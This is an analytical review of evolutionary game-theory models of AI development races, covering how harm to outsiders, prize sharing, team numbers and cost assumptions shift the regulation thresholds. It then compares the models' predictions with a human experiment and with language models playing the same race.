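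Detection itself is the cause here. It halves an unsafe developer's revenue against a safe rival, from 2.4 to 1.2. When both developers are unsafe, it cuts their revenue by only a quarter, from 2 to 1.5, because customers who leave one often go to the other. The penalty that deters a single developer is therefore larger than the loss to an unsafe group.

If a regulator detects unsafe development through inspections, the advice to monitor less means loosening a rule that is too strict for the level of risk. If customers or journalists detect it, the regulator may be unable to reduce that detection, and probably should not want to, because customers may have good reasons to abandon an unsafe product.

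Cimpeanu and colleagues studied this kind of reversed dilemma on networks. They left out conditional strategies and set p_fo to 0.6 in their main long-race examples, where developers collectively prefer safety once p_r exceeds about 0.22. In some of their networks, a few developers compete with many others while most compete with only a few. Unsafe behaviour was more common in these networks than in a population where everyone competes with everyone, so there was less need to promote risk-taking. Occasionally, these networks also had more unsafe behaviour in cases where developers would have been better off acting safely.

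A single committed developer could undo the effect. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made the best-connected developer always play SAFE, the whole population usually converged on safety, although this developer was only 0.1% of it. Developers collectively prefer that outcome at p_r = 0.3, but at p_r = 0.1 it reduces their payoff from about 1.15 per round to 1. The researchers expect that conditional strategies would weaken this drawback, but they did not test it.

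### When a disaster also hurts the rival

An appendix to *To Regulate or Not* examines what happens if a safe developer loses a fraction γ of its payoff when its unsafe rival has a disaster. At γ = 0 only the unsafe developer bears the risk, as in the basic model, and at γ = 1 the safe developer also loses its entire payoff.

In a short race this makes little difference, because a safe developer earns almost nothing against an unsafe one anyway. In a long race it makes safe strategies less attractive. The conditional threshold becomes the collective threshold divided by 2 − γ. With p_fo at 0.1, the conditional threshold rises from 0.247 at γ = 0 to 0.330 at γ = 0.5 and 0.495 at γ = 1. The always-safe threshold rises from 0.556 to 0.697 over the same range.

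At γ = 1, the conditional and collective thresholds are equal, just as they are when a conditionally safe developer bears the risk of its own unsafe rounds, because either assumption multiplies the developer's payoff against an unsafe rival by 1 − p_r. The paper concludes that shared risk enlarges the innovation zone and reduces the need for regulation in long races. This holds when monitoring is weak. With p_fo at 0.5, always-safe developers remain risk-dominant at every level of p_r even when γ is 1, so the dilemma caused by detection remains.

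The conclusion also depends on how the appendix treats two unsafe developers. It leaves their payoff at (1 − p_r) × UU for every value of γ, as if neither suffered from the other's disasters. If each runs a separate risk and a disaster to either one ruins both, they keep their earnings only when both escape, with probability (1 − p_r)². Developers then collectively prefer safety when:

p_r > 1 − √(SS/UU)

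At a p_fo of 0.1, this threshold is about 0.29, well below the published 0.495. At p_r = 0.4, an all-unsafe population would earn 0.71 per round, so encouraging risk-taking would make developers worse off. The squared version is not in the published papers, but it suits an analyst who expects accidents to damage the whole industry. The appendix's formula is right if one developer's disaster harms only careful rivals, or if a single event decides the fate of both unsafe developers.

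### How much the precautions cost

Without detection, the collective threshold reduces to 2c/b. Each developer receives b/2 from the market, so 2c/b is the share of revenue that a safe developer spends on precautions. An unsafe developer saves that share but loses everything with probability p_r, so the group is better off safe once p_r exceeds 2c/b.

The threshold of 0.5 in the standard example therefore follows from assuming that safety costs half of a developer's revenue. In the next table, b stays at 4, s at 1.5 and p_fo at 0, and only c varies. The conditional column uses the published payoff table, in which retaliation carries no risk.

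| Cost c | Share of revenue spent on safety | Collective threshold | Conditional threshold | Always-safe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

If safety costs 10% of revenue, reciprocity causes the reversed dilemma only when the probability of disaster is between 0.05 and 0.10. In that range, developers could gain at most about 6% by all being unsafe. The range disappears if conditionally safe developers bear the risk of their unsafe rounds.

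More competitors have the opposite effect, because in the version with several teams they all share the same market while each pays the full cost of its precautions. With N teams and no detection, the collective threshold is N × c/b. *To Regulate or Not* uses five teams and raises b to 6, which gives 0.83. With b at 4, five safe teams would lose money in every round. Adding teams can therefore make safety unprofitable in the model even if the technology is no less dangerous, so an analyst who adds a competitor should check whether it brings in new customers or only divides the existing ones.

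A low cost of precautions can also reverse the dilemma again. Suppose that c is 0.2, p_r is 0.2 and there is no detection. Developers earn 1.8 each if all are safe and 1.6 if all are unsafe, so they collectively prefer safety. But always-safe developers are risk-dominant only when p_r is above 0.27, so unsafe behaviour spreads if nobody retaliates. The long-term race then has the same dilemma as a short one, and a rule that forces safety helps. If developers retaliate by copying an unsafe rival, conditional safety is risk-dominant at p_r = 0.2, whether or not its unsafe rounds carry a risk, and the rule is unnecessary.

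## Checking which assumptions decide the answer

Some assumptions affect the zones whatever values an analyst chooses for the seven quantities. For example, the model counts only developers' payoffs, has two teams in each race and gives the whole prize to the winner. To see which of these matter, an analyst can change one at a time and recalculate the boundaries. The examples below use the standard values, with s at 1.5. The published papers contain the formulas for several teams, but not the other calculations.

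### Harm and benefit to outsiders

*To Regulate or Not* states that AI development should at least benefit developers and interested users, but its welfare test includes only the developers. Suppose each developer's disaster also harms outsiders, and let h be that harm, in units of a safe developer's payoff. In a short-term race, a safe developer earns 1 unit per round. If everyone is unsafe, each developer earns s × (1 − p_r) on average and causes an average harm of h × p_r. Society as a whole is then better off with safety when:

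p_r > (s − 1) / (s + h)

The threshold falls from 0.33 when h is 0 to 0.20 when h is 1 and 0.04 when h is 10. In the standard example, one unit of h is 50 per round and an unsafe race lasts about 67 rounds. An h of 1 therefore means about 3,300 in damage per disaster, a third of the prize, and an h of 10 means about 33,000.

Imitation still favours safety only when the disaster probability is above 0.78, because developers compare their own earnings, which don't include outsiders' losses. With h at 10, a rule that forces safety would therefore help at any probability from 0.04 to 0.78, and most of the innovation zone becomes part of the dilemma zone.

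It may be easier to ask how much harm would change the verdict. In a short-term race, that amount is (s − 1)/p_r − s. At p_r = 0.1 it is 3.5 units, slightly more than the prize, and at p_r = 0.01 it is 48.5 units, about 16 times the prize. A failed weapon could do that much damage, but a failed marketing tool is unlikely to. If the analyst counts payoffs per race instead of per round, developers already prefer safety at any level of risk, and harm to outsiders strengthens the case for safety.

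In a long-term race without detection, the threshold is 1/(2 + h) in the standard example. It falls from 0.50 when h is 0 to 0.33 when h is 1 and 0.08 when h is 10.

The advice to encourage risk-taking in the reversed dilemma is especially fragile. At p_r = 0.4 and p_fo = 0.1, each developer gains about 0.19 per round if everyone is unsafe. Harm to outsiders of 0.47 units per disaster cancels that gain, so the advice is wrong if the harm is even half of what a safe developer earns.

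Greater harm to outsiders, h, turns the reversed dilemma into an ordinary one, where unsafe behaviour spreads although society prefers safety. Without detection, conditionally safe developers resist unsafe ones only when the risk of disaster, p_r, is above 0.25. Once h exceeds 2, society prefers safety at some risks below 0.25, where unsafe behaviour spreads. If retaliation carries its own risk of disaster, unsafe behaviour spreads at risks up to 0.50, and any harm to outsiders creates an ordinary dilemma.

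The model also leaves out what users gain from the technology. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) warn in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that regulating a poorly understood innovation process can reduce those gains, even when regulators mean well. If users gain g units for every unit that developers earn, and lose that gain whenever a developer is ruined, the harm h in the formula becomes h/(1 + g). A harm of 10 and a gain of 9 then give the same threshold, 0.20, as a harm of 1 with no gain.

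Users might want more risk than developers do. If two unsafe developers finish together and only one is ruined, the other can still deliver the technology. Users who suffer no harm from disasters and value speed as much as the model does are then better off with unsafe developers whenever s × (1 − p_r²) is above 1, which holds for p_r up to 0.58. At p_r = 0.5, unsafe development would benefit these users and hurt the developers. An analyst who counts the harm to outsiders but not the benefits will therefore overstate the case for a rule.

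### More than two teams

With N teams in a short-term race, the group's threshold stays at 1 − 1/s. If all the teams are equally fast, they share the prize equally whether they are all safe or all unsafe. But imitation now selects safety only when:

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s)

H_N stands for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. If an equal share of the prize counts as one unit, a safe team wins one unit when all the others are safe and nothing otherwise. An unsafe team wins all N units if it is the only unsafe one, half of them if there are two, a third if there are three, and so on. The risk-dominance test for several teams adds up the payoffs for every possible mix, so the unsafe total is N × H_N, multiplied by the speed and by the chance of avoiding disaster.

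| Teams in the race | N × H_N | Imitation selects safety above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 29.3 | 0.98 |

A single unsafe developer is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize. If 90% of developers are safe, a safe developer with one rival has a 90% chance of facing no unsafe rivals. With four rivals the chance is 66%, and with nine it is 39%.

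As the number of teams grows, the compliance zone shrinks but never quite disappears under the formula in *To Regulate or Not*, although the paper describes it as disappearing. The worst outcome in the dilemma zone also becomes more severe. Just below the upper boundary, unsafe teams earn a third of what safe teams would when there are two teams, and about 9% when there are five.

N is the number of teams competing for the same prize, and Z is the number of developers who watch and copy each other. An industry may have 100 developers but hold races between only two or three of them, so the number of companies in the industry is the wrong value for N in the formula.

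In a long-term race, extra teams raise the collective threshold only if they divide the existing market. If revenue grows in proportion to the number of teams, from 4 for two teams to 10 for five, the threshold stays at 0.50 without detection.

Retaliation also works differently in a larger group. A conditionally safe team plays SAFE only if every other team did so in the previous round, so one unsafe team makes all the conditional ones unsafe. The threshold for conditional safety is the collective threshold divided by N, or c/b without detection. The researchers changed N but left c and b alone, which explains why they found an innovation zone of much the same size whatever the number of teams. If revenue does grow to 10, the conditional threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.10, and the reversed dilemma covers a wider range of risks. The reversed dilemma disappears if retaliating teams bear the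 risk of their unsafe rounds.

The number of teams may itself depend on regulation. Han and colleagues note that heavy regulation makes it harder for start-ups to enter the market and can leave a few large companies in control of it. In a short-term race, fewer competitors would make safe behaviour easier to sustain, although customers might pay higher prices.

### Failures that precautions cannot prevent

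In the model, a developer that always plays SAFE never has a disaster, but real projects fail for many reasons that no precaution would have removed. The researchers argue that a general risk of this sort would only weaken selection. If every project fails with the same probability p_g, whatever its developer does, every payoff in the table is multiplied by 1 − p_g. Both sides of each inequality shrink by the same factor, so the boundaries don't move.

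The differences between payoffs shrink too, which has the same effect as lowering the intensity of selection, β. At p_r = 0.8 and β = 0.01, a population that chooses between the always-safe and always-unsafe strategies is entirely safe 96% of the time. If 90% of all projects failed anyway, β would effectively be 0.001, and that share would fall to 58%.

An estimate of p_r should therefore include only the extra risk from skipping precautions. Suppose 40% of careless developers and 10% of careful ones are ruined. Their chances of survival are then 60% and 90%, so p_r is 1 − 0.6/0.9, or about 0.33. Using 0.40 instead would make a race on the boundary of the innovation zone appear to be well inside the dilemma zone.

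The argument is less exact in a long-term race, because a developer that fails has usually already paid for its precautions. If it can't recover those costs, the collective threshold without detection becomes 2c/b divided by 1 − p_g, where p_g is the general failure risk. A risk of 10% raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.56, and at 50% careful developers only break even.

General failures can also harm outsiders. With h at 10 and p_g at 0.1, a fully careful developer in a short-term race on average earns 0.9 units and does 1 unit of harm to outsiders. SAFE is still better than UNSAFE at any p_r above 0.04, but society would be better off with no race. The model cannot produce that result because it has no strategy for staying out of the race.

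*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar problem from the firms' side. In its model, firms race to build AGI when the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

### Other sources of speed and delay

In the model, a developer can get ahead only by skipping precautions, but real developers also differ in talent, data and computing power. Suppose one of two developers in a short-term race is naturally faster, and skipping precautions still multiplies either one's speed by 1.5. Assume also that both work out their best move rather than imitate others.

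If the leader is naturally more than 1.5 times as fast as its rival, it wins even when it plays SAFE and the rival plays UNSAFE. Its only reason to skip precautions is then to collect the prize sooner, which is worthwhile only when p_r is below 0.33. Skipping precautions is also best for the group only below 0.33, so the dilemma disappears.

A smaller lead has the opposite effect. If both developers play SAFE, the slower one is certain to lose the prize. It can overtake a careful leader by playing UNSAFE, so UNSAFE is its better choice if there is any chance of avoiding disaster. Both playing SAFE is therefore no longer stable even at p_r = 0.9, where two equally fast developers would both play SAFE.

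*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds something similar in a model of two states racing to deploy a risky technology. Each state's knowledge grows by chance, and in each period it can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. A state far behind tends to wait. A state that is behind but still has a reasonable chance of winning may deploy too early if it badly wants to avoid losing. If that state catches up, the danger falls, because it can then reach the same performance more safely.

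The standard model treats every pair of competitors as evenly matched, so an analyst should find out how far apart the real competitors are and whether the one behind could overtake by skipping safety precautions.

Carelessness might also slow the whole field down, with accidents and scandals lengthening any race that includes a careless developer by a factor m. The careless developer still beats a careful one, because the delay affects both. In a short-term race, the two boundaries become 1 − m/s and 1 − m/(3s). If races take 20% longer, the boundaries fall from 0.33 and 0.78 to 0.20 and 0.73. If they take 50% longer, carelessness no longer wins the prize any sooner, and the boundaries are 0 and 0.67, the same as when payoffs are counted per race.

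Extra delay hardly matters in a long-term race because the race is already so long, but losing customers does matter. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* criticises existing models for neglecting users, whose trust affects, for example, whether consumers take an AI system's financial advice or organisations use AI for critical work. If an entirely unsafe industry loses a quarter of its market, the collective threshold without detection falls from 0.50 to 0.33. If it loses half, developers are better off being safe at any level of risk.

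### A prize for the runner-up

The review supports its objection to winner-takes-all models by pointing out that open-source and proprietary AI models already coexist, with different specialities, prices and ways of being used.

To see how much this matters in a short-term race, let the slower developer receive a fraction z of the prize when the faster one finishes, even if the winner then has a disaster. Equally fast developers still split the prize evenly, so the collective threshold stays at 0.33. Imitation now selects safety when:

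p_r > 1 − (1 + 2sz) / (s × (3 − 2z))

| Runner-up's share of the prize | Imitation selects safety above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.59 |
| 40% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.17 |

When the runner-up gets 40% of the prize, the two boundaries meet and the dilemma zone disappears. This is because, for any s, the dilemma disappears if developers divide the prize in proportion to their speeds, and a safe developer with an unsafe rival has 40% of the total speed when s is 1.5. A larger share for the runner-up creates a reversed dilemma, in which developers are more careful than is good for them as a group.

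The assumption that the winner takes the whole prize probably deserves more attention than any other assumption about the market. Letting the runner-up keep even a fifth of the prize moves a short-term race at p_r = 0.7 from the dilemma zone to the compliance zone. In a long-term race it makes no difference, because the prize hardly affects the payoffs.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) reaches a compatible conclusion about military technology, which is that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory.

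Another question in the review is when profit-sharing reduces competitive pressure. In this model, that depends on who gets the money. If the winner pays a rival, the payment works like a runner-up's share and encourages safety. If the winner gives half the prize to the public, every prize in the payoff table halves, and the zones of a short-term race stay almost the same. Such a payment could still be worthwhile, but developers would have nearly the same reason to cut corners.

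### A disaster that strikes everyone

Researchers disagree about who would suffer most from an AI disaster. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* argues that many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users, unlike the risks of nuclear weapons. Stafford and colleagues instead assume a disaster that hurts both rivals equally, such as an accidental war or the theft of a dangerous weapon by terrorists.

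In their model, a disaster gives each state a payoff of −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is between 0 and 1 and measures the enmity between the states. Britain would lose little if the United States developed a new weapon first, so e would be low. Russia would lose more, so e would be higher. In every case, a disaster is worse than losing.

In a short-term race in Han and colleagues' model, losing is almost as bad as having a disaster. A careful developer that loses to a careless one earns next to nothing, and so does a careless one that has a disaster. This is why developers take such large risks in the model. This assumption about losses may be realistic for a start-up with a single product, but a large company has other businesses that a disaster could destroy.

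If a careless developer loses K units in a disaster on top of its gains, the collective boundary in a short-term race becomes (s − 1)/(s + K), the same as for harm to outsiders. Unlike in that case, the imitation boundary also falls, to (3s − 1)/(3s + 2K). It drops from 0.78 to 0.54 when K is 1, and to 0.14 when K is 10. Making developers pay for the harm they do to others would have this effect, as long as they had enough money to pay.

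A catastrophe that hits every developer in the population lowers all their payoffs by the same amount. It doesn't change which developers are doing better than others, so it has no effect on imitation. Like harm to outsiders, it lowers the collective boundary and leaves the imitation boundary where it was. States that think ahead, like those in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, do take a shared catastrophe into account, because their own choices affect how likely it is. But they may also deploy early to win before a reckless rival causes one.

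That motive disappears when a disaster harms only the state that deploys the system. Stafford and colleagues also examine this case. As a historical example, they cite the aviation accidents that killed more than 15,000 people on American soil while the US military moved quickly from biplanes to jets in the Second World War. Their main results still hold in this case, so the results do not depend on the disaster being shared.

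One of those results is that making a technology safer can increase the danger. In an example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version as soon as they can if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, both may instead wait at first and later deploy a weaker, safer version. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% can therefore make a disaster more likely. Further reductions help, because the states are already taking the largest risks available.

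Han and colleagues' short-term race has the same property. At p_r = 0.8, imitation favours safety, and a safe population has no disasters. If research makes careless work less dangerous and p_r falls to 0.7, imitation favours carelessness, and each developer eventually runs a 70% risk of disaster. Safety research near the upper boundary could therefore increase the risk of disaster unless a rule accompanies it.

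*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models a different choice, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety and so can be careful to different degrees. When more firms share the same pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed in total, which raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives. Extra teams also raise the risk in a short-term race, though through a different mechanism. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical market size.

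### How far each assumption moves the verdict

The ranking below is a judgement, because each shift depends on how much the assumption changes. Harm to outsiders comes first because it can reverse the advice in both kinds of race. "Collective" means the boundary above which safety is better for the group, or for society when outsiders are counted. "Imitation" means the boundary above which safe behaviour spreads. The long-term figures assume no detection.

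| Rank | Assumption | Change tested | Short-term race | Long-term race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only developers' payoffs count | A disaster costs outsiders 10 units | Collective: 0.33 to 0.04 | Collective: 0.50 to 0.08 |
| 2 | The winner takes the whole prize | The runner-up gets 40% | Imitation: 0.78 to 0.33 | No change |
| 3 | Speed comes only from skipping precautions | One developer is naturally faster | A large lead removes the dilemma; a small one makes mutual safety unstable | Collective: no change |
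| 4 | A disaster costs a developer only its gains | It costs 1 unit more | Collective: 0.33 to 0.20; imitation: 0.78 to 0.54 | Collective: 0.50 to 0.33 |
| 5 | Two teams compete | Five teams compete | Imitation: 0.78 to 0.94 | Safety loses money unless the market grows |
| 6 | Carelessness does not hold back the field | Races take 20% longer, or the industry loses a quarter of its market | Longer races: collective 0.33 to 0.20; imitation 0.78 to 0.73 | Smaller market: collective 0.50 to 0.33 |
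| 7 | Careful work never fails | 10% of all projects fail anyway | No change | Collective: 0.50 to 0.56 if costs are not recoverable |

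## Comparing the model with how people and language models play

The zones rest on the model's prediction about which behaviour spreads. That prediction can now be compared with actual choices from two 2026 studies. In July, Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people play the race, and in August *Humans Are More Diverse* reported how language models play it. The human experiment is part of Teesside University's project *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, which aimed partly to validate the theory's existing predictions.

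### The race as an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company and ran one race against one other person. In every round, each player chose either SAFE, which moved them forward one step, or UNSAFE, which moved them one and a half. They then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk. The race ended at random after at least five rounds, and lasted nine on average.

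Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, on top of the points earned in each round. The winner, but not the loser, could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who played UNSAFE in six rounds out of nine, with a maximum of 60%, had a 40% chance of losing everything. Players who tied split the prize, and each faced their own risk.

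### One group in each zone

The experiment's payoffs show which zone each group was in. Over nine rounds, two always-safe players earn 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. Two always-unsafe players earn 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 each if they avoid disaster. When an always-safe player meets an always-unsafe one, the safe player earns 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, and the unsafe player earns 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 if it avoids disaster.

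Players therefore collectively prefer safety when 59 > 68 × (1 − p_r), which gives the earlier boundary of about 0.13. Safety is risk-dominant when 59 + 5.4 > (121.6 + 68) × (1 − p_r), which gives the earlier boundary of about 0.66. The paper includes only the first boundary.

| Maximum risk | Zone | Payoff if both are safe | Payoff if both are unsafe | UNSAFE choices predicted | UNSAFE choices observed |
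|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Innovation | 59 | 61.2 | 99.2% | 64% |
| 60% | Dilemma | 59 | 27.2 | 98.0% | 56% |
| 90% | Compliance | 59 | 6.8 | 1.9% | 56% |

The predictions assume strong selection (β = 2) and include the strategy that starts with UNSAFE and then copies its rival. The observed shares cover rounds from the second onwards.

The model's boldest prediction is that unsafe play collapses at some maximum risk between 60% and 90%. No such collapse occurred, and the only visible drop was between 10% and 60%, where the model predicts hardly any change.

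The model's wrong prediction at 90% should worry a regulator most, because it implies that a safety rule is unnecessary there. Participants chose UNSAFE more than half the time, and a winner who chose it at the average rate had about a 50% chance of losing everything. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, participants earned 30 to 35 points each on average, and would have earned 59 if they had all played SAFE.

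The experiment is a limited test of the model, which describes where a population ends up after a long period of copying. Participants ran one race each and never learned what other pairs had earned, so they couldn't imitate successful players. The experiment therefore tests how newcomers play. Testing imitation would require each person to run many races and learn other people's earnings between races.

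### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected more SAFE choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They also expected participants who were more willing to take risks to choose UNSAFE more often, especially at 90%. They measured this willingness by having participants choose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70 points. Participants' choice of gamble did not predict how they played in the race.

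The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that participants were not behaving as the original model predicted. In a simple comparison, this group played UNSAFE significantly more often than either of the others. (One figure caption in the paper states the opposite, but the summary statistics are clear.)

Even that difference is uncertain. The groups took part one after another between June 2024 and July 2025, and they differed in composition. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality, sex, age and risk preference, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

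If the drop in unsafe play is real, older experiments suggest an explanation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both would be better off if both cooperated. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from many experiments in which people played this game repeatedly, and found that cooperation was more likely where it could be an equilibrium. In the race, if players can only be always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety becomes an equilibrium at a maximum risk of about 0.52. The 10% group was below that level and the other two were above it, which would produce a single drop in unsafe play between the 10% group and the others, as observed. Perhaps people respond to whether mutual safety is an equilibrium and not to whether it is risk-dominant, but three risk levels are too few to tell.

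### What participants responded to

After finding no support for their main hypotheses, the researchers looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that participants had about 2.4 times the odds of playing UNSAFE if their rival had just done so, in a regression that also accounted for their own last move and their position in the race.

This looks like the copying that conditionally safe developers do, but some of it may arise because some pairs are more careless than others throughout. Two careless people who happen to meet will seem to copy each other even if neither pays attention to the other. The researchers also ran the type of regression they had preregistered, which allows for such differences between pairs. In that regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move was less than half as large as in the comparable main regression, and it narrowly missed statistical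 significance.

The evidence is weaker for a second pattern, which gives the paper its title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. When both players had just played SAFE, each step of lead cut a participant's odds of playing UNSAFE by about a quarter. This effect is barely significant, and only in the regression that includes the first move. When the participant had just played UNSAFE and the rival SAFE, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment therefore somewhat supports the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, but less than the title implies.

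Participants who opened with UNSAFE were also more likely to play it later, with odds about a third higher.

These patterns explain little about individual choices. The best regression has a pseudo-R² of 0.04, when 0.2 already counts as an excellent fit. The data also can't show what a lead or a deficit causes, because a player's position depends on that player's own earlier choices.

### Opening with UNSAFE

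Fernández Domingos and Han added the "conditionally antisocial safe" strategy, which opens with UNSAFE, because many participants opened that way and then reacted to their rival.

This strategy beats an always-safe rival. It gets half a step ahead by playing UNSAFE in the first round, then plays SAFE because its rival does, and wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, its chance of disaster is only about 12%, and its expected payoff is about 97 points, compared with the 59 it would earn by always playing SAFE. (The payoffs in this part of the discussion follow from the experiment's rules but do not appear in the paper.) Always-safe play therefore cannot be an equilibrium when this strategy is available. The strategy would also work in the original model wherever a half-step lead decides the race.

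The result is less lopsided against a conditionally safe rival. Each player copies the other's previous move, so they take turns playing UNSAFE. The player who opens with UNSAFE is half a step ahead after an odd number of rounds and level after an even number. Its expected payoff is about 62 points at a maximum risk of 60% and about 47 at 90%, while two conditionally safe players earn 59 each. Conditional safety can therefore resist this strategy at 90% but not quite at 60%, which is why the strong-selection prediction changes so sharply between the two risk levels.

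At 90%, conditionally safe players also do surprisingly well against always-unsafe ones. They finish half a step behind and miss the prize, but they keep about 16.6 points of round revenue without any risk. An always-unsafe player expects only 6.8 points against another always-unsafe player. Deliberately losing scores higher than winning only because the rules exempt the loser from disaster.

### Why the model fits only with weak selection

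In the best fit that Fernández Domingos and Han report, β is only 0.01 and players try a random strategy 5% of the time. At this β, a player copies someone who earns 50 points more with a probability of 62%, not far above the 50% for someone who earns the same.

A good fit at such a low β is weak evidence for the model. If payoffs had no influence, the four strategies would be equally common, and UNSAFE would make up half of all choices at every level of risk, because each strategy has a mirror image with SAFE and UNSAFE swapped. The observed shares of 56% to 64% are not far from half, so almost any model close to random choice would fit reasonably well. The researchers also picked this model's strategies after seeing the data, which made a good fit easier to get. A harder test would be to use the same fitted values to predict the results of a new experiment, such as one with a smaller prize.

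For now, the experiment supports the model's components better than its forecasts. People seem to react to their rivals, and a high risk of disaster does not stop them from making unsafe choices. But with selection as weak as in the fitted model, an analyst should expect the mix of safe and unsafe choices to change only a little at a zone boundary, with both remaining common on either side.

### Language models in the same race

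*Humans Are More Diverse* had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Five are smaller, cheaper models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

A model can return a valid move without understanding the game, so the researchers first tested comprehension. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 41 kinds of question about the race and scored 685 answers. It answered questions about the rules correctly 97% of the time and looked up the payoff of a single round without error. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, the new state after a move 22% of the time, and an expected payoff 17% of the time.

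Qwen's choices also depended on the cover story, even though the rules stayed the same. It never played UNSAFE at any level of risk when told the race was about technology, but it did so up to about 33% of the time under other cover stories. This is a good reason to distrust simulations run without such checks. However, it provides little evidence about the seven models in the main comparison, which did not include Qwen and were not tested this way.

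The seven differed enormously. Over the first five rounds, the share of UNSAFE choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. The human figure on the same measure was 56%. For five of the models the study also breaks the shares down by risk, here over whole races:

| Language model | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
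|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models played more carefully as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly changed their play. None of the five came close to the predicted fall from 98% to 2% between the last two columns.

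Claude Opus 5 did switch abruptly, but at a different point. It played UNSAFE almost every time at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%, and its overall share of 33% implies that it was nearly always safe at 60% too. At all three risk levels, this is the behaviour players collectively prefer. These results don't establish that such a model escapes the dilemma, because its rival was a copy of itself that played the same way. The races didn't test how it would play against an opponent that kept playing UNSAFE.

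Groups with similar averages can also behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano's 54% is close to the human figure, but when the researchers trained a classifier to predict each group's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for humans and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied much more among themselves. A clustering algorithm found eleven common patterns in the players' first five rounds, though about 13% of players fitted none. Humans produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's play fell into three.

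In many cases, the wording of the prompt affected the language models' choices more than the risk of disaster did. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of UNSAFE choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among humans, measured taste for risk had made no difference. A simulated race can therefore have almost any outcome, depending on how its designer words the prompt, so it is not a sound basis for estimating how real companies will behave.

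### Three to five players

The study also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. The prize stayed at 100 and the round revenue at 4, however many players shared them. Putting these payoffs into the tests for several teams gives the boundaries below, which are not published results. The last two columns show how often each model played UNSAFE at a maximum risk of 90%.

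| Players | Players collectively prefer safety above | Imitation selects safety above | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 13% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 29% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 24% | 85% |

At a maximum risk of 90%, a fourth player moves the race from the compliance zone to the dilemma zone, so unsafe play should jump between the first row and the second. GPT-5-nano's share of unsafe play doubles there, but it also rose from 18% to 30% at a maximum risk of 60%, where the race is in the dilemma zone with either three or four players. GPT-5.4-nano's share barely changed. GPT-5-nano's jump is therefore probably not the one the evolutionary model predicts. It may be partly noise, because each figure comes from ten races. Another possible cause is that adding players made the prompt longer.

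When the prompt in these races did not describe the executive, GPT-5-nano played UNSAFE in 20% of rounds when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, it played UNSAFE in 63% of rounds when leading and 50% when last. The researchers suspect that this reversal is an artefact, since a player that keeps choosing UNSAFE tends to end up in the lead. The same problem affects the human data, and solving it would require an experiment with randomly assigned positions.

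### What happens in a longer race

Neither study varied the length of the race, although *To Regulate or Not* identifies this as the main thing to find out. The prize per round was always about 11, nearly three times the round revenue of 4, so the experiments represent short-term races, though not extreme ones. The model's predictions for long-term races, including the reversed dilemma, remain untested.

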